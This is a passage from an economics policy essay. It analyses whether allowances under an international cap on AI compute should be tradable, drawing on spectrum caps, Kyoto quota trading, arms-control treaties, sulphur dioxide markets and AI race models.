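In 1994 the FCC also adopted a spectrum cap, which barred any company from holding more than 45 of the roughly 180 megahertz then assigned to mobile phone services in any one area. This left room for at least four competitors. The FCC raised the cap to 55 megahertz in 2001 and ended it in 2003, after which it judged large purchases case by case.

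Several big mergers followed. When Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, the Justice Department made it sell spectrum in several markets. In 2011 the department sued to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile, and the companies abandoned the deal. These events do not show how much the cap had held back mergers, because demand for mobile data was growing quickly and companies might have wanted to merge anyway.

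By 2013 the two largest carriers, AT&T and Verizon, held 78 per cent of low-frequency spectrum. Low-frequency signals travel further and get through walls better, so a carrier needs fewer towers to cover the countryside. The other two national carriers, Sprint and T-Mobile, had almost none. As the FCC prepared to auction more, the Department of Justice (2013) urged it to adopt rules that would give the smaller carriers a chance to buy some.

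The department argued that large carriers might buy spectrum for its foreclosure value, which is the profit they protect by keeping it from competitors. Mobile carriers charged far more than it cost to serve an additional customer, so each stood to lose a lot if a competitor improved. A large carrier might therefore outbid a smaller one that would use the spectrum better, and might even leave it idle. The department expected the largest carriers' rivals to make the best use of new spectrum unless there was compelling evidence that the largest carriers were already using theirs efficiently and still lacked capacity.

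The department also acknowledged that a strict holding limit could waste some spectrum, because doubling a carrier's spectrum can more than double its capacity under some conditions. It thought these gains would taper off for very large holdings. It was sceptical of carriers that said they had no other way to expand. After AT&T and T-Mobile abandoned their merger, both found ways to expand their networks that they had earlier played down, such as reusing frequencies from older technology.

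AT&T's general counsel accused the Justice Department of trying to "rig" the auction, according to Next TV's *AT&T Accuses DOJ of Advising FCC to Rig Spectrum Auctions*. The Phoenix Center, a policy institute, objected that foreclosure value was not enough reason to favour Sprint and T-Mobile. Marx (2013), a former chief economist of the FCC, argued in a study posted on Verizon's website that both theory and evidence contradicted the claimed risk, and that limits on bidding would reduce auction revenue. The head of the department's antitrust division replied in 2014 that the risk was not merely theoretical, according to Next TV's *DOJ Reiterates Support for Low-Band Auction Rules*.

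In its filing, the department explained why a large carrier might buy spectrum to exclude a rival, but it did not measure how often this had happened. Measuring this would be hard, because a carrier that buys spectrum for future growth also leaves it idle for a while.

### When an auction picks the wrong winner

Mayo and Sappington (2016), in *When do auctions ensure the welfare-maximizing allocation of scarce inputs?*, worked out when foreclosure value leads to a bad result. They found that an unrestricted auction often gives the resource to the company that is best for society, but their *Technical Appendix* gives conditions under which the winner is not the best company for consumers.

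This example uses numbers that fit their formulas. Two carriers compete for 100 customers. After costs, the leader's service is worth $9 more per customer than its rival's. Customers' tastes are spread evenly between the two, and a customer whose taste matches one carrier exactly loses $10 of value by using the other. A block of spectrum would add $1 per customer to the value of the leader's service or $3 per customer to the rival's.

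| | Leader gets the block | Rival gets the block |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | $889 | $720 |
| Rival's profit | $222 | $320 |
| Combined profit | $1,111 | $1,040 |
| Customers' gain, compared with the first column | – | $82 |

The leader will bid up to 169 dollars and the rival up to 98, so the leader wins. If the rival won instead, customers would gain 82 dollars, which is more than the 71 dollars the companies would lose together.

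The leader wins the block because of foreclosure value, which is what it gains by keeping the block from its rival. The leader would earn 845 dollars if nobody got the block, so using the block is worth only 44 dollars to it. The other 125 dollars of its bid is foreclosure value. The rival would gain 75 dollars from using the block, so it would win if each company bid only what the spectrum was worth in use.

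In this model, the company with the better service wins every small block, even if the other company would improve more with it. This happens because the two companies earn more together when one is well ahead, since they then compete less closely for the same customers. The leader's win often does no harm. If the block improved both services equally, customers would also want the leader to have it, because more of them use its service. But the auction gives the block to the wrong company when the weaker one would make much better use of it.

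### What happened when the FCC reserved spectrum

In 1996 the FCC reserved one group of licences for companies below a certain size and let them pay in instalments. A start-up called NextWave bid about 4.7 billion dollars and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC tried to take the licences back, and the dispute lasted until NextWave won in the Supreme Court in 2003. The public went without most of the service for years, and NextWave then sold much of its reserved spectrum to two large carriers, Cingular and Verizon. Much of the failure came from the credit terms, which let a company with little money bid a great deal.

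For the auction that the Justice Department had written about, the FCC reserved up to 30 megahertz in each area for companies that held little low-frequency spectrum there. This time the reserve was for companies that could afford to build a network. By the time the auction ended in 2017, T-Mobile had spent about 8 billion dollars of the nearly 20 billion total, AT&T had spent less than 1 billion, and Verizon had bought no licences.

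T-Mobile's position clearly improved, but how much the reserve contributed is uncertain. The two largest carriers showed so little interest that T-Mobile might have won much of the spectrum anyway. The effect on competition is also hard to judge, because T-Mobile took over Sprint in 2020, reducing the number of national carriers to three.

The lost revenue Marx warns about is a loss to the government but not necessarily to society, because a lower price leaves the companies with more money. Society loses only if the spectrum goes to a company that uses it less well, or if the government has to replace the revenue with taxes that do harm. When high bids consist largely of foreclosure value, as in the example above, part of the revenue comes from customers who will pay more later.

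### What carries over to compute

The fisheries consolidated mainly because one boat could do the work of several. A compute cap could have a similar effect on data centres. If it forced some chips to stand idle, owners would save money by retiring old, power-hungry chips and moving the allowances to newer ones. That would concentrate compute among cloud companies with efficient data centres, but which AI developers rented the chips would still depend on what each would pay to use them.

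Compute allowances, like fishing rights, are likely to be owned by some parties and used by others. Clam plants leased tags from dozens of owners, and halibut owners hired skippers. AI labs already rent most of their chips. If a government tracked only who owned the allowances, it could find hundreds of small holders while a few labs did most of the computing. Even the clam ownership records were misleading until GAO traced the families and companies behind the names.

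Timing probably matters too. Alaska set tight limits before anyone had bought large holdings, but the clam council waited 32 years and then set limits above what the largest owner held. A limit that forces companies to sell rights they have already paid for meets much stronger opposition.

Fishery and spectrum caps differ from a compute cap most in their purpose. A catch limit protects the fish stock, which is just as safe if one company catches 28 per cent of the clams. The spectrum cap existed to keep mobile phone companies competing, and regulators were glad to see each of them grow by offering better service. Neither government was trying to hold back the most capable user. Limits of 25 or 35 per cent may be enough to stop a company from controlling prices, but they are little help in judging how much compute a frontier lab could hold before it escaped the restraint that a compute cap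 was meant to impose.

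## Trade when states hold the quotas

In the fishing and spectrum markets, companies held the rights. Under an international cap on compute, governments would probably receive the allowances first, because treaties bind states. Each government could pass its quota to domestic companies, leave it unused or sell it abroad.

Many countries would object to dividing the cap by present use, since that would lock in the American lead. If they divided it by population or in equal shares instead, most would receive more than they could use and would have a lot to sell, mainly to the countries that host frontier labs.

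### Selling quota that nobody needs at home

The United States has ended up with 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China with about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is less certain. An earlier Epoch AI count of large computing clusters put it at 15 per cent in May 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such counts of Chinese systems as lower bounds.

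Suppose the world now uses 100 units of compute, of which the United States uses 72, China 10 and all other countries 18. A treaty halves the total to 50 units and allocates them to countries in proportion to population. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent. The ordinary cost of a unit is 1, and demand in every country has an elasticity of 1, so use halves when the full price doubles.

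| | Quota | Use without trade | Use with trade | Allowances bought or sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 2 | 36 | buys 34 |
| China | 8.5 | 8.5 | 5 | sells 3.5 |
| All other countries | 39.5 | 18 | 9 | sell 30.5 |
| World | 50 | 28.5 | 50 | |

Without trade, the other countries leave 21.5 allowances idle, and the world uses much less compute than the treaty permits. With trade, an allowance sells for 1, so no government has a financial reason to leave one idle. The United States buys those 21.5 allowances and another 12.5 that China and the other countries would have used. Trade raises world compute use by 75 per cent and makes American use 18 times as high.

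The effect on the total depends on how tight the cap is:

| Total cap | World use without trade | World use with trade | US use without trade | US use with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 100 | 4 | 72 |
| 50 | 28.5 | 50 | 2 | 36 |
| 25 | 23.3 | 25 | 1 | 18 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 14.4 |

With a cap of 100, trade cancels the treaty's effect completely. Below a cap of about 23, the other countries as a group would use their whole quota themselves, so trade would change who uses the compute but not the total. In practice, some quota would still go unused at that cap, because a few countries outside the United States and China have many chips and most have hardly any.

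Negotiators who expected trade could set a lower cap. The world would use as much compute under a cap of 28.5 units with trade as under a cap of 50 without it, but the United States would use 20.5 units instead of 2.

The 34 units would cost American buyers about 141 billion dollars a year if the October rental price of 2.77 dollars an hour is typical. This estimate relies on Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

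If the sellers acted together, they could earn more by selling less. For example, if they sold the United States only 16 units, American use would fall to 18, the allowance price would rise to 3, and the sellers' income would rise from 34 to 48. If quotas were based on population, China and India would together hold more than a third of the total, so some coordination is conceivable. Coordination would also restrain American labs more than a competitive market would.

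A ban on selling allowances would not by itself keep spare quota idle. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because many systems are available through the cloud. If the treaty counted the chips on each country's territory, an American lab could rent a data centre in a country with spare quota, much as Chinese labs already rent chips abroad. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count compute against the quota of the user's country.

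### Kyoto's hot air

Governments have already traded national quotas, including some that their holders did not need. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrial countries in 2008–12, in most cases to below their 1990 levels. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels. Their emissions were already far lower because their economies had collapsed with the Soviet Union, so they received allowances for pollution they were not going to produce. Critics called this surplus "hot air".

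By the end of 2012, countries together held more than 13 billion tonnes of unused allowances, according to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2013). Russia held 5.8 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion and Poland 0.8 billion. Carbon Market Watch (2012) calculated that the total was almost three times the European Union's annual emissions.

When a country buys a surplus allowance, it can emit another tonne, but the seller does not cut its own emissions. Persson and Azar (2003), in *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, therefore saw no climate benefit in such sales. They also doubted that European countries, Japan and Canada would want to pay billions of dollars for surplus allowances.

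Japan and Spain were among the main buyers, but buyers took up only a small part of the surplus, partly because the United States, which many had expected to be the largest buyer, never ratified the protocol. Kyoto shows how easily a treaty can create surplus quota, but it is weak evidence about how much frontier countries would buy under a compute cap. A compute cap would have little effect without the United States, so the biggest buyer would have to take part.

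The protocol required purchases to be supplemental to domestic cuts. The European Union wanted a numerical ceiling, but the rules that countries adopted in 2001 required only that domestic action be a significant part of each country's effort.

Even a numerical ceiling on allowance purchases might have little effect on compute. Without trade, the United States in the example has to cut its use by 70 units. If it could cover up to half of that cut with purchased allowances, it could buy 35 and use 37. It would use only 36 in a free market, so the ceiling would change nothing. A ceiling of one third would limit its use to about 25 units.

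Unsold surplus allowances were still a problem because countries could save them for the next period. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, PBL, a Dutch government research institute, concluded that ignoring the surplus would undermine any later agreement. But it also warned that Russia might leave if other countries cancelled its allowances. At a conference in Doha in 2012, governments kept the old surplus but made it nearly impossible for a country that chose a weak target to build up a new one. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs*. Several likely buyers, including the EU and Japan, declared they would not buy the old surplus.

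The chance to sell also gives countries a reason to ask for larger quotas than they need. Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own climate targets and can sell emissions reductions to one another. The economist Fabre suspects that some developing countries chose weak targets hoping to sell more. In talks on a compute cap, governments could similarly exaggerate how many chips they planned to install.

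### Why a government might refuse to sell

A company usually sells an allowance to the highest bidder, but a government may fear that the buyer will use the compute against it. IFP, an American think tank, wants to restrict exports of powerful AI chips to China to keep the United States' lead in compute as large as possible. By the same reasoning, China might keep the 3.5 allowances it sells in the example, whatever the United States offered.

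Other governments might sell only to allies. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) ask in *The Compute Coalition* how to build the future of AI in "the Free World", a question about a bloc of countries rather than a world market.

A government may also keep its quota because it wants an AI industry at home. The French government and the heads of 25 cloud companies have urged the European Commission to reserve part of public purchasing for European providers, according to ICLE, a law and economics institute that opposes the idea. Governments that accept higher prices to support local cloud companies might also turn down money for their allowances.

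Refusals to sell can have a large effect. Suppose China and countries holding half of the other nations' quota will not sell, while the rest sell to whoever pays most. In the earlier example, American use would fall from 36 units to about 19, and almost 11 allowances would go unused.

But the allowance price would rise from 1 to about 2.7, and the countries still willing to sell would earn about three times as much as before. Each government that refused would give up more money than it would have in an open market. Governments would therefore be most tempted to sell, perhaps through a neutral country, when the refusals were working.

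### Transfers under arms treaties

Arms treaties also divide a total between countries, but their negotiators have been much warier of trade. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and other capital ships of five powers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of replacement ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Article XVIII forbade the five powers to pass a warship to any foreign navy "by gift, sale or any mode of transfer" (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). They had to sink or break up most of their surplus ships, or make them unfit for combat.

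Suppose Italy had been free to sell half of its tonnage quota to Japan. The five navies together would have been no larger, and Italy and Japan might both have been better off. But Japan's limit would have risen from 60 to 77 per cent of the American limit, and the United States had joined the treaty partly to prevent such a rise.

A pollution treaty can allow a trade like this because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever country emits it. The harm from a battleship, however, depends on who owns it and how many ships the owner's rivals have, so a sale can make a third country less safe even when it leaves the total unchanged.

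The treaty also banned any single capital ship of more than 35,000 tons, and no country could exceed that limit by giving up smaller ships. Several proposals for AI agreements work similarly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four set compute thresholds, with strict limits on total training compute ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the Washington treaty's list of ships to be scrapped. If a treaty bans training above a fixed size, a country that trains no models has no spare quota to sell.

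The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let countries shift their limits, but only within an alliance. It divided 22 states into two groups, which matched NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and allowed each group 20,000 tanks. A country could raise its limit if another member of its group lowered its limit by the same amount. It had to give all the other parties 90 days' notice, according to the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). If a country kept fewer tanks than its limit without lowering the limit, no other country gained a right to more.

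Moving tanks from one NATO member to another did not change the balance between the alliances, which the negotiators wanted to preserve. They also limited any one country to 13,300 tanks, about a third of the total for both groups. The Soviet Union could therefore hold up to two-thirds of its group's tanks.

A compute treaty with the same rule would limit frontier labs to the quotas of their own bloc. If the United States and its allies had a fifth of the world's people, they would hold 10 of the 50 units in the example. American labs could use at most 10 units, even if every ally sold them its whole quota.

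The division into groups stopped making sense when the Warsaw Pact dissolved and some of its former members wanted to join NATO. Zellner and Dunay's *When the Past Meets the Future* (1998) describes the negotiations that followed. NATO proposed national limits that any two countries could exchange. Russia at first wanted every change to require the consent of all parties, but later gave way.

The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) let any country raise its limit if another agreed to a matching cut. In each five-year period, a country could add no more than 40 tanks or 20 per cent of its original limit, whichever was greater, and never more than 150 tanks without the consent of all parties.

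The 1999 agreement also required countries to give up part of their overall limit to bring stored weapons into active service. A country with some tanks in storage could raise its limit on active tanks by one if it cut its overall limit by four. Each extra active tank therefore used up five storage places, the one it left and the four given up. At that rate, the 21.5 idle allowances in the compute example would add only about 4.3 units of active use.

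Nobody knows how well these rules would have worked. NATO members refused to ratify the agreement until Russia kept a promise to withdraw troops from neighbouring countries, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia stopped taking part in the original treaty in 2007.

### Whether poorer countries gain by selling

The case for letting poorer countries sell allowances is that they gain nothing from those they cannot use unless somebody buys them. Equal Right, a campaign group, makes a similar case for carbon. It proposes a global scheme that combines shared national allowances with dividends and grants, and calculates that this would raise income in low-income countries by $1,058 per person in the first year.

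Selling compute quotas would bring in much less. At the prices used above, a country that sold its whole quota under the population rule would earn about 25 dollars per person a year. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people would earn about 2 billion dollars a year, which could pay for schools, power stations or rented compute. If demand from frontier labs kept growing under a fixed cap, the income would grow too.

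Equal shares would be much less fair to people in large countries. If each of the 193 UN members received the same quota, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, could earn around a billion dollars a year, or about 100,000 dollars per person. India would receive less than a dollar per person.

Income from selling quota could also persuade countries to join. A treaty needs to include countries with few chips, because labs could otherwise build data centres there to escape the cap. PBL's warning about Russia suggests that governments may treat even unneeded quota as an asset and leave the treaty if others take it away.

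The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) defends trade on the grounds that it moves scarce frontier compute to the highest-value uses. But a hospital in a poor country might save many lives with a unit of compute and still be unable to outbid an American lab.

The main objection to sales is that a poor country may be selling its chance to develop its own AI. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* gives one geopolitical and two altruistic reasons for sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries. The altruistic reasons are economic growth and technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to shape its own AI development. Money from selling allowances can support growth, but a country that always sells its quota gains little control over the technology. The European cloud companies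 that want protection from foreign competitors have a similar concern, though they also have a commercial interest in that protection.

This objection is much stronger against permanent sales than against annual ones. Suppose a country permanently sells one unit of quota when a year's allowance costs 1. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the sale brings in 20 if everyone expects the price to stay the same. If the annual price instead rises to 5 after ten years, the quota was worth about 69. A country that sold one year at a time would receive the higher price, or could use the quota itself.

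Annual sales still carry some risk. A country that has sold its quota every year for ten years may have few data centres or engineers when it wants to use the quota itself. Its government may also rely on the income and find it hard to stop selling. The buyer may have built data centres that it would have to shut down without the quota, so it would have a strong reason to press the seller to renew.

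## Whether concentration defeats the purpose of the cap

Trade benefits society as a whole only if the gains to buyers and sellers of allowances exceed any harm it adds for everyone else.

How much harm trade adds depends on why compute is harmful. If only the total amount matters, as with carbon dioxide, trade adds none. If a frontier leader does more harm with a unit of compute than other users would, every unit it buys from them adds to the harm. People disagree about which of these is true of AI. A model of trade cannot resolve that disagreement, but it can show how large the extra harm must be before trade does more harm than good.

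### The break-even point

In the leader example with a cap of 50 units, each side starts with 25 and trade moves about 9.1 units to the leader. When the leader uses q units, its marginal value is (50/q)². Its gain is the area under that curve between 25 and 34.12 units:

2,500 × (1/25 − 1/34.12) ≈ 26.7.

The other users' marginal value is (50/q)^(2/3). Falling from 25 to 15.88 units costs them

3 × 50^(2/3) × (25^(1/3) − 15.88^(1/3)) ≈ 16.7.

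The net private gain is therefore about 10.0, or 1.1 for each unit moved. If moving a unit to the leader adds more than about 1.1 of harm, free trade is worse than no trade. This threshold is about half the full price of compute (2.15) and slightly below the price of an allowance (1.15).

The average hides a wide range. The first unit sold to the leader creates 2.4 of private value, and the last creates almost none. Some of the trade can therefore be worth having even when all of it together is not:

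| Extra harm per unit moved | Net gain from free trade | Best number of units to move | Net gain at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | −3.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | −12.8 | 0 | 0 |

When the extra harm is 0.5 per unit, free trade is still better than a ban, but trading the last 2.3 units does more harm than good. Every sale to the leader does more harm than good only when the extra harm exceeds 2.4 per unit.

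Harm may also jump once the leader has enough compute to train a dangerous model. Suppose that model takes 30 units to train. The leader has 25 units without trade and 34.1 with it, so trade is worthwhile only if the model would cause less than 10.0 of harm. If the model took 20 units or 40, trade would not change whether the leader could train it.

At the prices used in the treaty example, the gain of 10.0 is worth about 42 billion dollars a year if the 100 units in use before the cap represent all the world's AI compute. If trade raised the yearly probability of a 10 trillion dollar disaster by about 0.4 percentage points, the expected loss would cancel that gain. Nobody can measure a change that small in the risk from AI, so people who agree about everything else could still disagree about whether to allow trade.

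### Health damage from sulphur dioxide trading

Researchers could estimate the harm from sulphur dioxide because they know roughly how the gas spreads and what it does to people. Chan and colleagues estimated that trading saved about 200 million dollars in 2002, and they also estimated how trading affected health.

They began with the same 761 generating units they had used to estimate the savings. Under trading, health damage from these units was $170 million lower than under a uniform rule, with about 25 fewer deaths (all damage figures are in 1995 dollars). But this comparison leaves out much of the effect of trade. The units emitted about 7 million tons, while that year's allowances covered only 5 million, and they bought allowances from other units to cover two-thirds of the difference. The uniform rule had the same total emissions, so it already included those purchased tons.

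The researchers therefore made a second comparison, covering every unit in the programme, between actual emissions in 2002 and a scenario in which each unit emitted only what its own allowances permitted, including any saved allowances it used that year. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases, so any difference in damage came from where the emissions took place. They used a computer model to estimate how each plant's emissions affected fine particles in each county's air and how many deaths resulted, and valued each death at $6 million in 2000 prices.

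Trade raised health damage by 2.1 billion dollars, or 1.8 per cent, and caused 386 more deaths that year. It increased the damage in every version of the estimate. The increase was 750 million dollars when the researchers put a lower value on each death, and 3.4 billion when they assumed that particles are more deadly.

This happened because low-sulphur coal comes mostly from western states, so eastern plants paid more to cut emissions and bought allowances from western plants. More people live near and downwind of the eastern plants, so the buyers were the plants whose emissions did the most damage. Economists had warned on theoretical grounds that trading may be no better than direct regulation when the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from them are high in the same places.

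Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the 2.1 billion dollars in damage from the 200 million in savings. The damage figure covers every unit in the programme, while the savings figure covers only 761 of them. The study therefore does not show that trading did more harm than good overall.

Even small differences in harm per unit can matter. Damage averaged almost 12,000 dollars per ton of emissions, while an allowance cost about 160 dollars. If a ton did 2 per cent more damage at the buyer's plant than at the seller's, the extra damage exceeded the price of the allowance.

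A compute cap would have the same problem if the users who value compute most also do the most harm with it. That is likely if the main danger comes from frontier research, because a lab would bid high for compute that lets it build a more capable model. It is less likely if the main danger is fraud or spam, since many small users could carry out either with older models.

### Why fewer frontier developers might be safer

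Some researchers argue that a race between many developers is more dangerous than a race between few. If they are right, trade might reduce risk by concentrating compute.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

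Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. The two effects balance when

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win and so bears less of the risk that it creates by cutting corners.

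If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level s equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because the second team is then likely to be closer behind.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 1:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 8, two teams | µ = 8, five teams |
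|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

A higher µ means that capability matters more than risk-taking. In one case, with µ at 8 and each team knowing only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two. Only low-capability teams take risks in that case, and such a team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

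In this model, trade would reduce the danger if it drove some labs out of the race or widened the leader's lead. But it might instead concentrate compute in two labs as closely matched as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the labs' capabilities were public, the winner would then take almost no precautions, because its lead would be close to zero.

Newer models partly support the case for fewer developers. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. A cap creates a similar situation because it fixes the pool. But in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in the same paper, even two companies may race indefinitely if their shared risk of disaster is low. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

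*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the probability of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero, and subsidising the more productive developer is often better than subsidising the others. In an allowance market, the leader gets more compute but has to pay for it, so this result does not carry over exactly. When the model's developers are alike, making compute more expensive for all of them increases safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A tight cap could therefore make developers less careful even without trade.

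A more practical argument for concentration is that auditing three companies would be easier than auditing thirty. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with extensive access inside AI companies check what those companies use their compute for. But fewer companies would not necessarily mean fewer data centres to visit, because frontier labs rent chips from many suppliers. Auditors also could not ignore other compute users, since the cap would still apply to them.

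### Would a leader use its lead to be careful?

A lab with a comfortable lead can stop to test a model without losing first place. Anthropic's own rules include a version of this idea. Until February 2026, the company pledged to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors.

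If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that "highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security.

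Anthropic explained the change by arguing that a developer that paused alone would let developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a similar explanation from an executive, who said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is direct evidence that a close race made at least one lab less willing to bind itself. The change was smaller than it looked, though, because the old pledge already let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not have similar ones.

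Anthropic also promises to delay, even without a lead, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. That condition would be easier to meet with two competitors than with ten, so concentration might help here too. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. A lab can therefore be cautious without a lead, but Anthropic does not firmly promise to pause in those other cases.

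This policy has several weaknesses as a reason to allow trade. It binds only one company, and trade gives compute to the highest bidder, whether or not that bidder has made such a promise. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead. Williams and Freund support much of the new policy but note that it still relies largely on self-reporting. They also thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused under the old policy.

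Pausing would be expensive for a leader that had bought its lead. In the example, the leader's 34.1 allowances are worth about 39 a year, which it would give up if it left them idle. If it sold them, its rivals could buy them and catch up. It could avoid both problems by using the compute to serve customers during the pause, provided it had enough customers and a model safe to offer them.

A cap might still make such pauses easier if the government published who held the allowances, because a leader could then see whether any rival had enough compute to overtake it soon. Anthropic's promise requires that kind of evidence. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, more information about rivals often increases the danger, because a team that learns a rival is close behind takes more risks.

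### What is lost when there are fewer developers

Trade also speeds up the leader. Suppose a training run would take the leader six months on all 50 of its units without a cap. Under the cap, the run takes a year on 25 units without trade and just under nine months on 34.1 units with trade. Trade cancels more than half of the delay the cap would otherwise cause.

If trade speeds up the leader, other developers might speed up too, even though they would have less compute. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they could learn from would be less capable and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. By the same reasoning, a faster leader would give its followers more to copy.

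Followers may also become less careful as they fall behind. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each team picks its safety level once, but in a real race labs can react to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people choosing between safe and unsafe development and, as its title indicates, links unsafe choices to being behind. The players were not running AI companies, so this is only suggestive. Governments may react similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be lagging behind a rival country. If trade concentrated compute in one country, another might accept such a risk.

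An allowance market can also put cautious labs at a disadvantage. Suppose a lab uses a quarter of its compute for safety work that earns it nothing, and an otherwise identical lab does no safety work. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the cautious lab buys 13 per cent less compute than the other at the same price and has 35 per cent less for everything except safety. With an elasticity of 0.5, it buys 15 per cent more to make up for the safety work, but still has 13 per cent less for everything else. Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes avoiding a systematic disadvantage for cautious labs among its five criteria for good policy.

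Another of their criteria is to avoid regulation that someone could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. If only one or two labs could afford to train frontier models, their customers would have nowhere else to go when prices rose or terms changed. A government might also find it hard to discipline a company its agencies relied on. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, aims for many developers at the frontier in its AI 2040 plan.

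Rivals also check each other. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if it is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt. This promise has little effect unless competitors develop better measures. Researchers outside the labs provide another check, but in the example, trade cuts the combined compute of everyone except the leader by more than a third. Fist and colleagues observe that much of the best information about automated AI research already stays inside companies. If universities and independent testers sold their allowances, they would have less compute to check the companies' claims.

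The case for fewer developers is therefore strongest when one lab is clearly ahead, is cautious and submits to outside inspection. An allowance market selects only for willingness and ability to pay, so it could produce either a leader with those qualities or two reckless labs that are close in capability.

### What trade does to each purpose of a cap

Governments could have several reasons to cap compute, and trade affects them differently.

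In the leader example, trade weakens the cap's ability to slow the frontier but does not eliminate it. Governments could compensate by lowering the cap. With trade, a cap of about 30 units would leave the leader with roughly 24, slightly less than the 25 it gets under a cap of 50 without trade. But the others would have only about 6, a large sacrifice to hold back one user. Lifland and colleagues would instead restrict how frontier companies use their compute. They define pacing the frontier as moderating when AI systems above a certain level of capability appear, which does not require limiting every use of AI.

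If the worry is the gap between the leader and everyone else, a tradable cap can be worse than no cap. In the example, the leader had as much compute as all the others combined before the cap, and has more than twice as much as they do under a tradable cap of 50 units.

**Limiting total AI activity.** A government might want to limit how many AI agents run at once, or how quickly AI takes over people's work. Trade does little damage to this purpose if holders would have used all their allowances anyway. It does more damage if some allowances would have gone unused, as in the treaty example, where trade raised the world's compute from 28.5 units to 50. Even when total compute stays the same, a unit that moves from a recommender system to a frontier lab's coding agent could affect far more jobs.

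Whether trade saves energy depends on what the government caps. Suppose the leader's chips do 1.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as the others'. If the cap limits compute, moving 9.1 units to the leader saves about a third of the electricity those units used before. If the cap limits electricity, as Bornstein and Bedi propose for inference, total electricity use stays the same, but the leader gets 1.5 times as much compute from each unit it buys as the seller did, so trade would increase AI activity. A data centre also does more harm on a crowded power grid than on one with power to spare, so trade could repeat the sulphur dioxide problem by moving computing to places where it does more harm.

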